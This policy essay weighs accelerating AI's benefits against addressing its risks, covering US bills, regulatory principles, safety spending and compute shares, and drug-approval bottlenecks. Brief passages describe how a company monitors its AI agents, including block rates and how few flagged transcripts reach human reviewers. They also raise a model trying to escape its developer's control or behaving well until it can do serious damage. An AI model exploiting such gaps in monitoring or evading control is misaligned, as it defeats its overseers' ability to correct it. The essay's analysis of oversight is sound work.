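# Should AI policy put accelerating benefits or addressing risks first?

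## What would it mean to put AI's benefits or its risks first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, budgets and company decisions that shape how people build and use AI. Much of it serves one of two aims. Accelerating benefits means helping people gain from AI sooner, for instance through new medicines or better schooling. Addressing risks means making harm from AI less likely or less severe, through research, testing, regulation, security or preparation. Governments and AI companies pursue both aims with limited money, staff, computing power and political time, so they have to decide how to divide these resources between the two.

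Suppose a legislature has time to pass only one of two AI bills before its session ends. One would speed up approval of drugs that AI helped design. The other would require independent testing of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before companies release them. Which should it pass first?

The US Congress was in roughly this position in 2026. In July the House of Representatives passed the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which concerns what evidence from tests outside human trials is accepted by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The bill would replace references to animal testing in the FDA's rules with a broader category that includes computational models, according to the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Statement from the Physicians Committee on House Passage* (2026). The Senate had passed its own version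 the previous December. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the law firm Akin Gump called the path forward unclear in *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026).

Bills aimed at AI's risks were further behind. In September Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the November midterm elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By early December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would set up testing and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

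The real case is more complicated than the invented one because the drug bill took very little time. The House passed it by unanimous consent, according to *House Passes FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (Office of Congressman Vern Buchanan, 2026). That procedure takes hardly any floor time but fails if any member objects. Kennedy planned to try the same procedure for a narrow bill requiring an AI "kill switch" under company control, and told Everett and Gold he was unsure whether anyone would object. A contested bill needs negotiators, hearings and allies, which may well be scarcer than floor time.

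### The argument for changing priorities

One argument for dividing effort differently has four steps:

1. Governments and companies could still do a great deal to speed up AI's benefits.
2. They are doing little about its risks.
3. Their money, staff, computing power and political time are limited.
4. So they should change their priorities.

The problem is that step 4 leaves the direction of the change open. People who focus on step 1 will want benefits first, while those who focus on step 2 will want risks first.

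Daniel Castro, in *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, puts AI's benefits first. He writes that Congress has considered dozens of AI bills and the states have proposed hundreds more, but relatively little of this activity aims to get people to use AI. He thinks policymakers spend too much time designing guardrails for roads they have not built. He proposes a national strategy that might pick ten promising sectors, set adoption targets and make federal agencies explain where they fall short. Castro accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he would dispute step 2 as a description of how lawmakers spend their time.

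In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Miles Brundage accepts both steps 1 and 2 and puts risks first. He expects society to miss "very low-hanging fruit" among AI's benefits because nobody tried very hard to get them. He also thinks safety research, which makes AI models less likely to cause harm, gets too little money compared with research that makes them more capable. Since AI is moving faster than government, he wants policymakers to practise triage by dealing with the worst dangers and accepting that some benefits will come late and some lesser harms will happen. At best, he hopes to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that would have been possible if AI were advancing more slowly. Brundage runs an organisation that works on AI auditing, so he has a stake in one of the remedies he recommends.

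Settling a disagreement like this requires knowing the marginal return on each side, which is the good done by one more unit of effort, rather than the average good done by all the effort so far. Moving an hour of work from benefits to risks makes sense if that hour would do more good on risks. Steps 1 to 3 don't give the marginal return for either side.

B can be small even where the opportunity is huge, if companies and their customers would seize it anyway. Brundage argues that many people will do useful things with AI unprompted, because it serves goals they already have. Castro has a decent counterexample in electronic health records, which took roughly $40 billion of federal spending and then years of further regulation to spread through American medicine. R can be small even where almost nobody is working on the problem, if nobody knows what to do with the extra hour. Both numbers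 usually fall as more people work on a problem, because the first people take the easiest gains, so a good case for shifting some effort is rarely a case for shifting all of it.

### What someone might be prioritising

"Putting risks first" could refer to how fast frontier AI develops, how money and staff are divided, or which issues come first on the political agenda. People often argue about one of these while their opponents are thinking of another.

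On speed, putting risks first means pacing, or deliberately slowing improvements in frontier AI without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Hashim and colleagues describe one of the three bills before Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal AI office require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Putting benefits first means letting developers go as fast as they can, or helping them go faster.

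For money and staff, putting benefits or risks first means giving one a larger share than the other. When Canada's government assembled a task force on AI strategy, four of its thirty members focused on safety, according to one of the four, writing in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026). "Everyone else was there to talk growth," the member wrote. The ratio gives some idea of what the government wanted advice about, but it is a crude measure, because four safety specialists might still win the argument and a task force has no budget to hand out.

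The political agenda sets the order in which issues are taken up, and that order matters more when laws are slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so if an election delayed a bill like that, the delay would add to those 18 months.

A government can put risks first in some areas, such as regulation, and benefits first in others, such as spending or the order of legislation, without contradicting itself. It could cap the growth of frontier capabilities and spend nine-tenths of its AI budget on getting existing models into clinics and schools. Or it could leave developers alone, fund a very large safety research programme, and make faster drug approval the first bill of the session. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for both mandatory testing of frontier models, with government power to block a release, and faster approval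 of new medicines. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would be subject to the testing.

### Faster models, faster use, faster discoveries

The word "accelerate" is just as ambiguous. It can mean faster frontier development, which produces more capable models sooner. It can mean faster diffusion, which brings existing technology into use sooner, as when a hospital starts using a model that has been on sale for a year. It can also mean faster progress in downstream applications, which gets products and discoveries made with AI, such as drugs, teaching tools or materials, to people sooner.

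AI's benefits can grow without faster frontier development, because models can already do more than most institutions use them for. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) calls this gap a capability overhang, and recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Organisations took about fifteen years to catch up with what the machines could do. If the present gap is large, people could keep gaining from AI for a good while even if frontier development slowed down, provided someone did the work of getting institutions to use it.

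Amodei bases his position on the difference between AI itself and its downstream applications. With frontier models, he worries about dangers that appear quickly and that nobody has handled before. With drugs that AI helps create, he worries more that regulators will delay progress, because their procedures assume that candidates arrive more slowly and often fail. He therefore wants stricter rules for the models and faster approval for the drugs. He thinks faster approval may also help defend against biological attack.

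How cleanly policy can separate the three processes depends on the instrument. Castro argues that pausing research, banning new data centres or holding back frontier models would make AI harder to deploy at scale as well as harder to develop. He is right about data centres, which run models for users as well as training new ones, so a ban would slow all three processes. The great medical advances that Amodei has in mind also presumably depend on better models than hospitals can buy today. But an order blocking one dangerous model would leave every existing model in use, and governments could speed up drug approval without loosening the rules on frontier AI.

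### The benefits and the risks in question

The most commonly cited benefits are faster science, higher productivity and better public services. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* lists scientific progress, productivity and better forecasting among its ten priority benefits. Castro adds private tutoring for every student, better diagnosis and safer transport. Amodei expects the largest humanitarian gains to come from medicine: more drug candidates, more effective drugs, treatments for diseases that have never had one, and perhaps whole new classes of therapy. These benefits differ in how much they depend on government. A firm can buy a model to answer customers' emails faster, but a new drug needs a regulator's approval.

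The risks range from worse versions of familiar harms to unprecedented disasters. The OECD names more sophisticated cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation, accidents in critical systems, concentration of power, and deeper inequality. Amodei adds lasting job loss, and would require testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Brundage draws his triage line at about the level of these two risks. He places an engineered pandemic that kills billions above the line and widespread addiction to AI or a badly unjust economic transition below it, and says society will probably fail to avoid everything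 below.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Regulators often have to decide before anyone knows how large a benefit or risk will be. Two principles offer opposite defaults for such cases, and *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, places them at the two ends of the debate over AI regulation.

The precautionary principle favours protection under uncertainty. Under its standard statement, Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Critics usually attack a stricter version. In a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, Castro and Michael McLaughlin describe a rule under which governments restrict a technology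 until those proposing it prove it harmless. Drug approval comes close to this, since a company may not sell a new medicine until it has satisfied the regulator that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends precaution to AI, arguing that scientists have not settled whether AI threatens humanity's existence and that a threat this large could call for regulation even while it remains unsettled.

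The critics' objections are weaker against the Rio wording than against the strict rule. The Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, which might well include testing frontier models. The strict rule has a problem with delay, because keeping a good drug off the market also does serious and irreversible harm to the patients who die waiting for it.

Under the innovation principle, the default is to let new technology go ahead. In ITIF's version, most innovations benefit society and pose modest risks, so governments should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary. The European Union has a milder version. Since 2016, its guidance for lawmakers has required them to consider effects on innovation while maintaining Europe's standards of protection, according to Renda, Dell’Aquila and colleagues (2026) in *Assessment of the state of play of the innovation principle*. Industry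 first advocated the idea in the context of the precautionary principle, according to Renda and Simonelli (2019) in *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle*. A summary of that study hosted by LUMSA, an Italian university, reports that the principle lacked a clear legal basis and an agreed definition, and had so far had limited impact. The European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* cites a life sciences strategy that invokes the principle to get medical innovations to market faster.

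ITIF's case depends on the inference that the next technology will probably turn out well because most earlier ones did. That inference is reasonable for a tutoring app but much weaker for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, because the record of earlier technologies contains only mistakes from which people recovered.

Waiting for better evidence makes change harder, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

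Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought future models might help someone build a biological weapon, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then could easily have targeted the wrong problems. Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules had already had this problem. Requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest dangers were left out. So Anthropic backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, and Amodei now says the evidence is strong enough for binding rules. Brundage, by contrast, thinks a lot of valuable time was lost in 2025. He thinks that year's disclosure laws let a company publish a worthless safety policy and still comply.

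Each of them describes a real drawback, but the drawbacks arise at different times. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), which discusses the work of the governance scholar Matthijs Maas, explains that early action is easy but uncertain, while delay makes the risks clearer but the remedies harder to put in place. Many risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and code, became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). Collingridge thought governments could manage the dilemma. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, he wanted them to act early with rules they could revise as evidence came in.

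The dilemma also applies to benefits. Amodei expects computer simulation to replace some of the slow experiments that drug regulators require, and he wants regulators to work out now what proof they would accept. If they wait until the methods are proven, companies will spend years running unnecessary tests, but standards written too early may be for the wrong methods.

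## How much is being done about AI's risks?

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that very little was being done. They estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and they wanted at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their claim is now out of date about the total amount of safety work, which probably costs billions of dollars a year. Governments also have their own testing bodies, and at least one company measures how much of its computing power goes to safety research. But spending on building AI has grown about as fast as spending on safety, so the claim still holds up fairly well about safety's share.

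### Philanthropic grants

Philanthropists paid for much of the early research on AI safety, and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) still gives more than all other philanthropic funders combined. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks, made about $400 million of public grants in 2025 and may make $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and its total to date rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 but may give around $250 million in 2026.

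Including the smaller funders, the total is roughly $550 million for 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals count some dollars twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. The 2026 total also depends on plans and on doubling half-year figures, so it could easily be off by a few hundred million dollars.

These totals use a broad definition of safety. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. Other funders pay for policy work and training newcomers to the field. Counting only technical research on keeping models from causing harm would give a smaller total.

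Even the broad total looks small next to what companies spend. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute (computing power) and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a year of philanthropy would cover about two and a half weeks of Anthropic's spending. Grants look set to triple in a year, which is unusually fast growth for a charitable cause, but they are only roughly keeping pace with the two leading companies' compute spending, which has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

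### Computing power inside companies

AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, Wheatley reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

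So far the 6% is Anthropic's own count. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

Anthropic considers the estimate conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. The company left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. It also noted that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a compute share is a poor guide to the total effort. That seems fair, since someone studying how a small model represents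 a lie needs far fewer chips than someone training the next large model, and might do just as much good.

However, safety research's 6% of R&D compute is a smaller share of all compute. The accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before a planned sale of shares, allow a rough estimate. Gan calculates from them that paying customers took up at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If R&D took between 60% and 73% of the total, safety research got about 4% of all compute spending.

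In dollars, though, 4% is a lot. Applied to nearly $10 billion a quarter, it would come to almost $400 million, or around $1.5 billion a year, not far short of everything the main philanthropic funders may give in 2026. This assumes that the July week was typical and leaves out salaries. Still, an estimate of the world's safety effort that counts only grants probably misses more than half of it.

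In 2023, OpenAI promised a much larger share. It pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans acts as people intend. The pledge did not cover compute secured later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 1.2% of the 2025 capacity. Chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received might also have counted as "secured", which would raise the figure. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

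One company also can't represent the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the US, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades measure safety practice rather than spending. But if the grades are even roughly right, it would be a mistake to assume that every developer devotes as much to safety as Anthropic does.

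### Staff and publications

Headcounts are less encouraging. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) writes that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries perhaps 300 people, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands. Olson calls the estimate rough, and it depends heavily on whose job counts as safety-oriented. For example, an engineer who protects a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft may do more to prevent a catastrophe than someone with "safety" in their job title.

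*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses an AI model to estimate from the titles of companies' research outputs whether each is about safety, and tracks how the safety share changes over time at each company. The shares are hard to compare because the companies publish differently. Google DeepMind keeps an index of papers, while the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from posts on their websites. The study therefore treats DeepMind's share as a better guide to how its researchers spend their time.

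A more basic problem with counting publications is that companies have an incentive to publish safety results, which make them look responsible, and to withhold methods that give them an edge over rivals. A company could publish mostly safety research while doing mostly capabilities research. So Anthropic's 6% of compute can't be read as an improvement on the 1 to 3% of publications that Bengio and colleagues reported.

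### Public bodies

The United Kingdom has made one of the larger public commitments. In October 2026 its government announced an extra £120 million ($161 million) for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources to the lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

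How much of the same package counts as spending on AI's risks depends on the definition. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents it as a plan to spread AI's opportunities, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. Four security programmes receive £415 million, or two-thirds, of the £621 million that EconoTimes could itemise. But that includes £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber shield. The AI Security Institute alone receives £120 million, about a fifth of the itemised total. Neither fraction describes Britain's whole AI budget, since the announcement doesn't cover everything the government spends on AI.

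The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for it, about a sixteenth of what Britain has just added to its own institute's budget.

Public funding is new, and it matters beyond its size because a government tester can examine several companies' models and doesn't depend on their sales. But Anthropic spends $161 million on compute in about a day and a half, and the institute has to keep up with several companies.

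### Why the published ratios disagree

People who want to show that safety gets almost nothing, or that it gets plenty, can both find real numbers to use.

| Safety effort | Set against | Ratio | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money for the UK AI Security Institute ($161 million) | Anthropic's compute commitments (about $800 billion) | 0.02% | Hürriyet Daily News; Mowshowitz |
| The same | Anthropic's compute spending at its late-2026 annual rate (nearly $40 billion) | 0.4% | Hürriyet Daily News; Josh You |
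| Possible philanthropic grants in 2026 ($1.8 billion) | The same | 4.5% | Funders' grants and plans; Josh You |
| Anthropic's safety research compute | Its AI R&D compute | 6% | EconoTimes |
| UK security programmes (£415 million) | Itemised funding in the October package (£621 million) | 67% | EconoTimes |

The smallest and largest ratios differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The $800 billion figure, from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is money that Anthropic has promised to pay over many years, so comparing it with one grant is somewhat misleading. The choice of companies also matters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Dividing their safety compute by the world total instead of by their own total would therefore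 probably more than halve the share.

Deciding what counts as safety research is harder than choosing a denominator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI follow human wishes, but it also turned awkward text predictors into products that hundreds of millions of people use. The work was plainly both safety research and product development, so it doesn't fit a count that assigns everything to one category or the other.

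One solution is to count anything that advances capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to disclose how they divide their compute so that outsiders can verify a slowdown, and a loose definition would let a company evade the limits by relabeling capabilities work as safety work. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

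They use an invented disclosure to show how much safety's share of compute depends on the rule for what counts as safety. In it, capabilities R&D takes 64% of a company's compute, other R&D takes 4% and safeguard classifiers take 4%. If only the other R&D counts as safety work, safety gets 6% of R&D compute. Adding the classifiers to both safety work and total R&D raises the share to 11%. If a quarter of the capabilities R&D also makes models safer, and the company counts all of that quarter as safety too, the share rises to 33% without any change in the company's work. That is the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

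Auditors could reduce disagreement but probably not end it. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error in such disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, audits would be accurate enough to check whether capabilities research had fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example of pacing, but not to check a safety share of 4%, which is smaller than the error. Anthropic's accounts also aren't ready for such an audit because, as Gan notes, the company plans and assesses its compute as one pool and not workload by workload.

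Gan also gives a reason to care where the line between safety and capabilities research falls. In his model, a regulator fixes how a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers before anyone knows how well safety research works. In one version, this ignorance can leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Finding out whether safety research also speeds up capabilities removes that whole gap, while finding out whether safety research is weak removes none of it. The numbers come from an assumed scenario, so they aren't much use as forecasts, but the reasoning is sound. If safety research also makes models more capable, it delays progress less, so the regulator can require more of it for the same delay.

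### Does ordinary work on security and reliability count?

The best argument against the claim is that people are doing a great deal about AI's risks without calling it safety. Companies secure their systems, fix models that make mistakes, and obey laws that predate AI. Most tallies of safety work leave this out, and they are badly wrong if it reduces the risks that matter most.

Security has the strongest claim to count as work on AI's risks. Anthropic (2026) says in its annual *Public Benefit Report* that defenders used its model Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Once someone fixes those flaws, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a hospital becomes less likely. Good security also protects the weights of frontier models from thieves who might strip out the safeguards. It could also help against a model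 that tries to escape its developer's control, because the model would have fewer flaws to exploit. It does much less to stop someone from designing a biological weapon with a model they're allowed to use.

Companies would work on making AI reliable even if nobody worried about existential risk, because no customer wants an agent that deletes the wrong files. Some of that work also reduces catastrophic risk, since a model that follows instructions is easier to control. But customers reward companies for fixing the failures they notice, and they wouldn't notice anything wrong with a model that behaved well until it had the chance to do serious damage. A perfectly obedient model would also obey a user who wants to hurt people.

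Companies' monitoring of their own AI agents falls between ordinary reliability work and safety research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer, so human attention is spread thinly. Even so, this is a serious effort aimed directly at loss of control, and a count of research papers or grants would not include it.

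Legal compliance is probably the weakest candidate. Much of it concerns privacy, copyright and discrimination, which are real problems but don't threaten civilisation. Even rules meant to prevent catastrophe can misdirect effort, as Anthropic's voluntary safety rules did.

Liability law also gives AI companies a reason to prevent harm. People harmed by a defective or negligently designed product can often sue the company that made it, and AI companies have no general exemption. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The threat of a lawsuit can motivate companies even when officials haven't foreseen the harm, which is a considerable advantage when a technology changes this fast.

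Liability works best for harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for, such as those caused by a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. It works less well for an engineered pandemic. Victims would have to show that the pandemic wouldn't have happened without a particular model, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the world economy trillions of dollars, whereas Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Once the possible damages exceed a company's assets, making the disaster ten times worse doesn't increase what the company stands to lose, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue.

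## What holds back AI's benefits, and could policy speed them up?

Governments can do a great deal to speed up AI's benefits only if something they control is holding those benefits back. This is clearest in medicine, where a drug can't reach patients until a regulator approves it. In science and education, the evidence from 2026 points more often to crowded laboratories and students who ignore the AI tutors they've been given, and wider access to AI models does little to solve either problem.

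### Why speeding up one stage isn't enough

To develop a new drug, researchers look for a promising molecule, test it in cells and animals, run trials in people and then apply for approval. If AI speeds up one stage, the total time falls only by the time saved in that stage, and the stages it doesn't speed up soon become the bottleneck, accounting for most of the wait.

Suppose that discovery takes four years, that testing and approval take another seven, and that AI cuts discovery to one.

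| Years | Discovery | Testing and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| AI speeds up discovery | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| AI makes discovery instant | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| AI speeds up discovery, and reforms save two years of testing | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Making discovery four times as fast shortens the wait for the drug by only 27%. Even an AI that found the molecule instantly would save only one more year.

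The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI might find better molecules as well as find them sooner. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never win approval. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many approved drugs, although no single drug would arrive earlier.

It's also too optimistic because it follows one drug and ignores the other drugs waiting to be tested. If laboratories used to produce 10 candidates a year and AI lets them produce 40, but hospitals and regulators can handle only 12, the queue grows by 28 a year. A reform that shortens the testing of each drug won't necessarily let the system test more drugs at once. That may take more trial sites, patients and reviewers.

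### Approving drugs faster

In June 2026 Amodei argued that AI will run into both problems. He says a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in the US and Europe. He blames part of that time on rules written assuming most candidates will fail. If AI leads to many more candidates reaching regulators, he expects the increase to "jam or overload this system" unless regulators reform.

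Some of the delay should shrink without reform, because drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Large effects can also qualify a drug for existing accelerated routes to approval. Recruiting fewer patients takes less time, but it doesn't shorten any follow-up period the trial requires.

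Several of Amodei's proposals concern the early stages. AI models could predict whether a compound is toxic, reducing the need to test it on several species of animal. They could also predict how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug and how the drug affects the body, which would help companies choose doses. Trials often test a wide range of doses because nobody knows which will work best, so a better first guess would mean fewer groups of patients.

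His other proposals change the trials themselves. In a normal trial, researchers compare patients who get the drug with a control group who don't. A synthetic control arm replaces some or all of the control group with data on how similar untreated patients have fared, so the trial needs fewer recruits. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial can finish sooner if it measures whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer. Amodei thinks surrogates matter most for ageing and diseases like Alzheimer's, where the real outcome can take many years to appear. He would also use large datasets to check which biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease, are reliable.

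He also wants regulators to consider more flexible forms of accelerated approval for treatments that unexpectedly work very well. He thinks countries could test and approve AI-enabled drugs faster if they harmonised their approval rules.

Regulators have already started on some of this. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on how companies should show that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use in a drug application. In April it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made versions of immune proteins) and some other drugs, replacing it partly with AI models of toxicity. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued its first favourable opinion on an AI method for drug trials, a tool that helps pathologists judge liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a fatty liver disease. The FDA qualified the same tool that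 December. In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. This is the kind of advance work Amodei asks for, but general principles and one tool for reading biopsies are still far from trials with simulated patients.

Other measures speed up the review of a finished application. The FDA's national priority vouchers, introduced in June 2025, aim to cut a review from ten or twelve months to one or two. A reform of EU medicines law, on which negotiators agreed in December 2025, would cut the EMA's assessment from 210 days to 180. These savings are welcome but small, because testing takes up most of the seven-year pipeline in the example. Cutting ten months from that pipeline would reduce the total from eight years to about 7.2.

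Faster approval could mean weaker evidence, which could let through drugs that don't work or that kill people. Amodei shares this worry and says nobody wants "a crop of snake-oil drugs". Relying on surrogate endpoints has harmed patients before. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial that researchers stopped early in 1989, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

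The record of accelerated approval is mixed as well. Aaron Kesselheim's group at Harvard reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, follow-up trials had shown that fewer than half of these uses helped patients live longer or better. Some of the trials were unfinished, so the other drugs may not be useless, but patients spent years taking drugs that nobody had shown to help them.

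Changing the rules can still be worthwhile. With HIV, regulators accepted the amount of virus in the blood as a surrogate, and effective drugs reached dying patients years sooner. But some of Amodei's reforms are much safer than others. If an AI model picks the wrong dose, the trial will probably reveal it. If it misses a toxic effect, the early human trials may reveal it, though volunteers could be harmed. No later step is designed to detect a misleading surrogate or a badly matched synthetic control arm, because regulators base the approval itself on them.

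The reforms also conflict somewhat with their purpose. Amodei hopes AI will produce entirely new kinds of therapy, but developers train and check their models against existing drugs, so the predictions will probably be least reliable for the drugs that differ most from those. A sensible compromise would be to accept simulation first for familiar kinds of drug, and to approve promising new kinds early only if the company has already started a trial that could show the drug doesn't work. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to require that such a trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

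### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists already describe a queue like the one Amodei predicts for drug regulators. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

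Scientists spend some of the seven hours they save checking the AI's work. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time on checks. For someone who saves seven hours, that's more than an hour and three-quarters. The savings are also self-reported. Hall notes that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users, and many of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI.

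How much AI helps depends heavily on the field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. In April 2026, Rock-Torcivia reported in *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI’s value* that only 1% of the life science professionals surveyed saw AI having value in the wet lab, where people handle real chemicals and tissue. Robots can take over some of that work, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they're mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

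The economic model in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, suggests that current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise 15- or 16-fold, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The summary adds that the researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. This also limits the benefits for medicine, which depends on both fields.

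Scientists also use AI most for tasks that may not have been holding them back. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Faster writing is useful, but it won't speed up research much if experiments are the slow part.

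More papers don't guarantee faster progress either. According to Physics World, James Evans and his colleagues studied 41.3 million papers and concluded that scientists who use AI are more productive and advance faster in their careers, but that research as a whole narrows its focus. A government that judged its AI programme by the number of papers would miss this narrowing.

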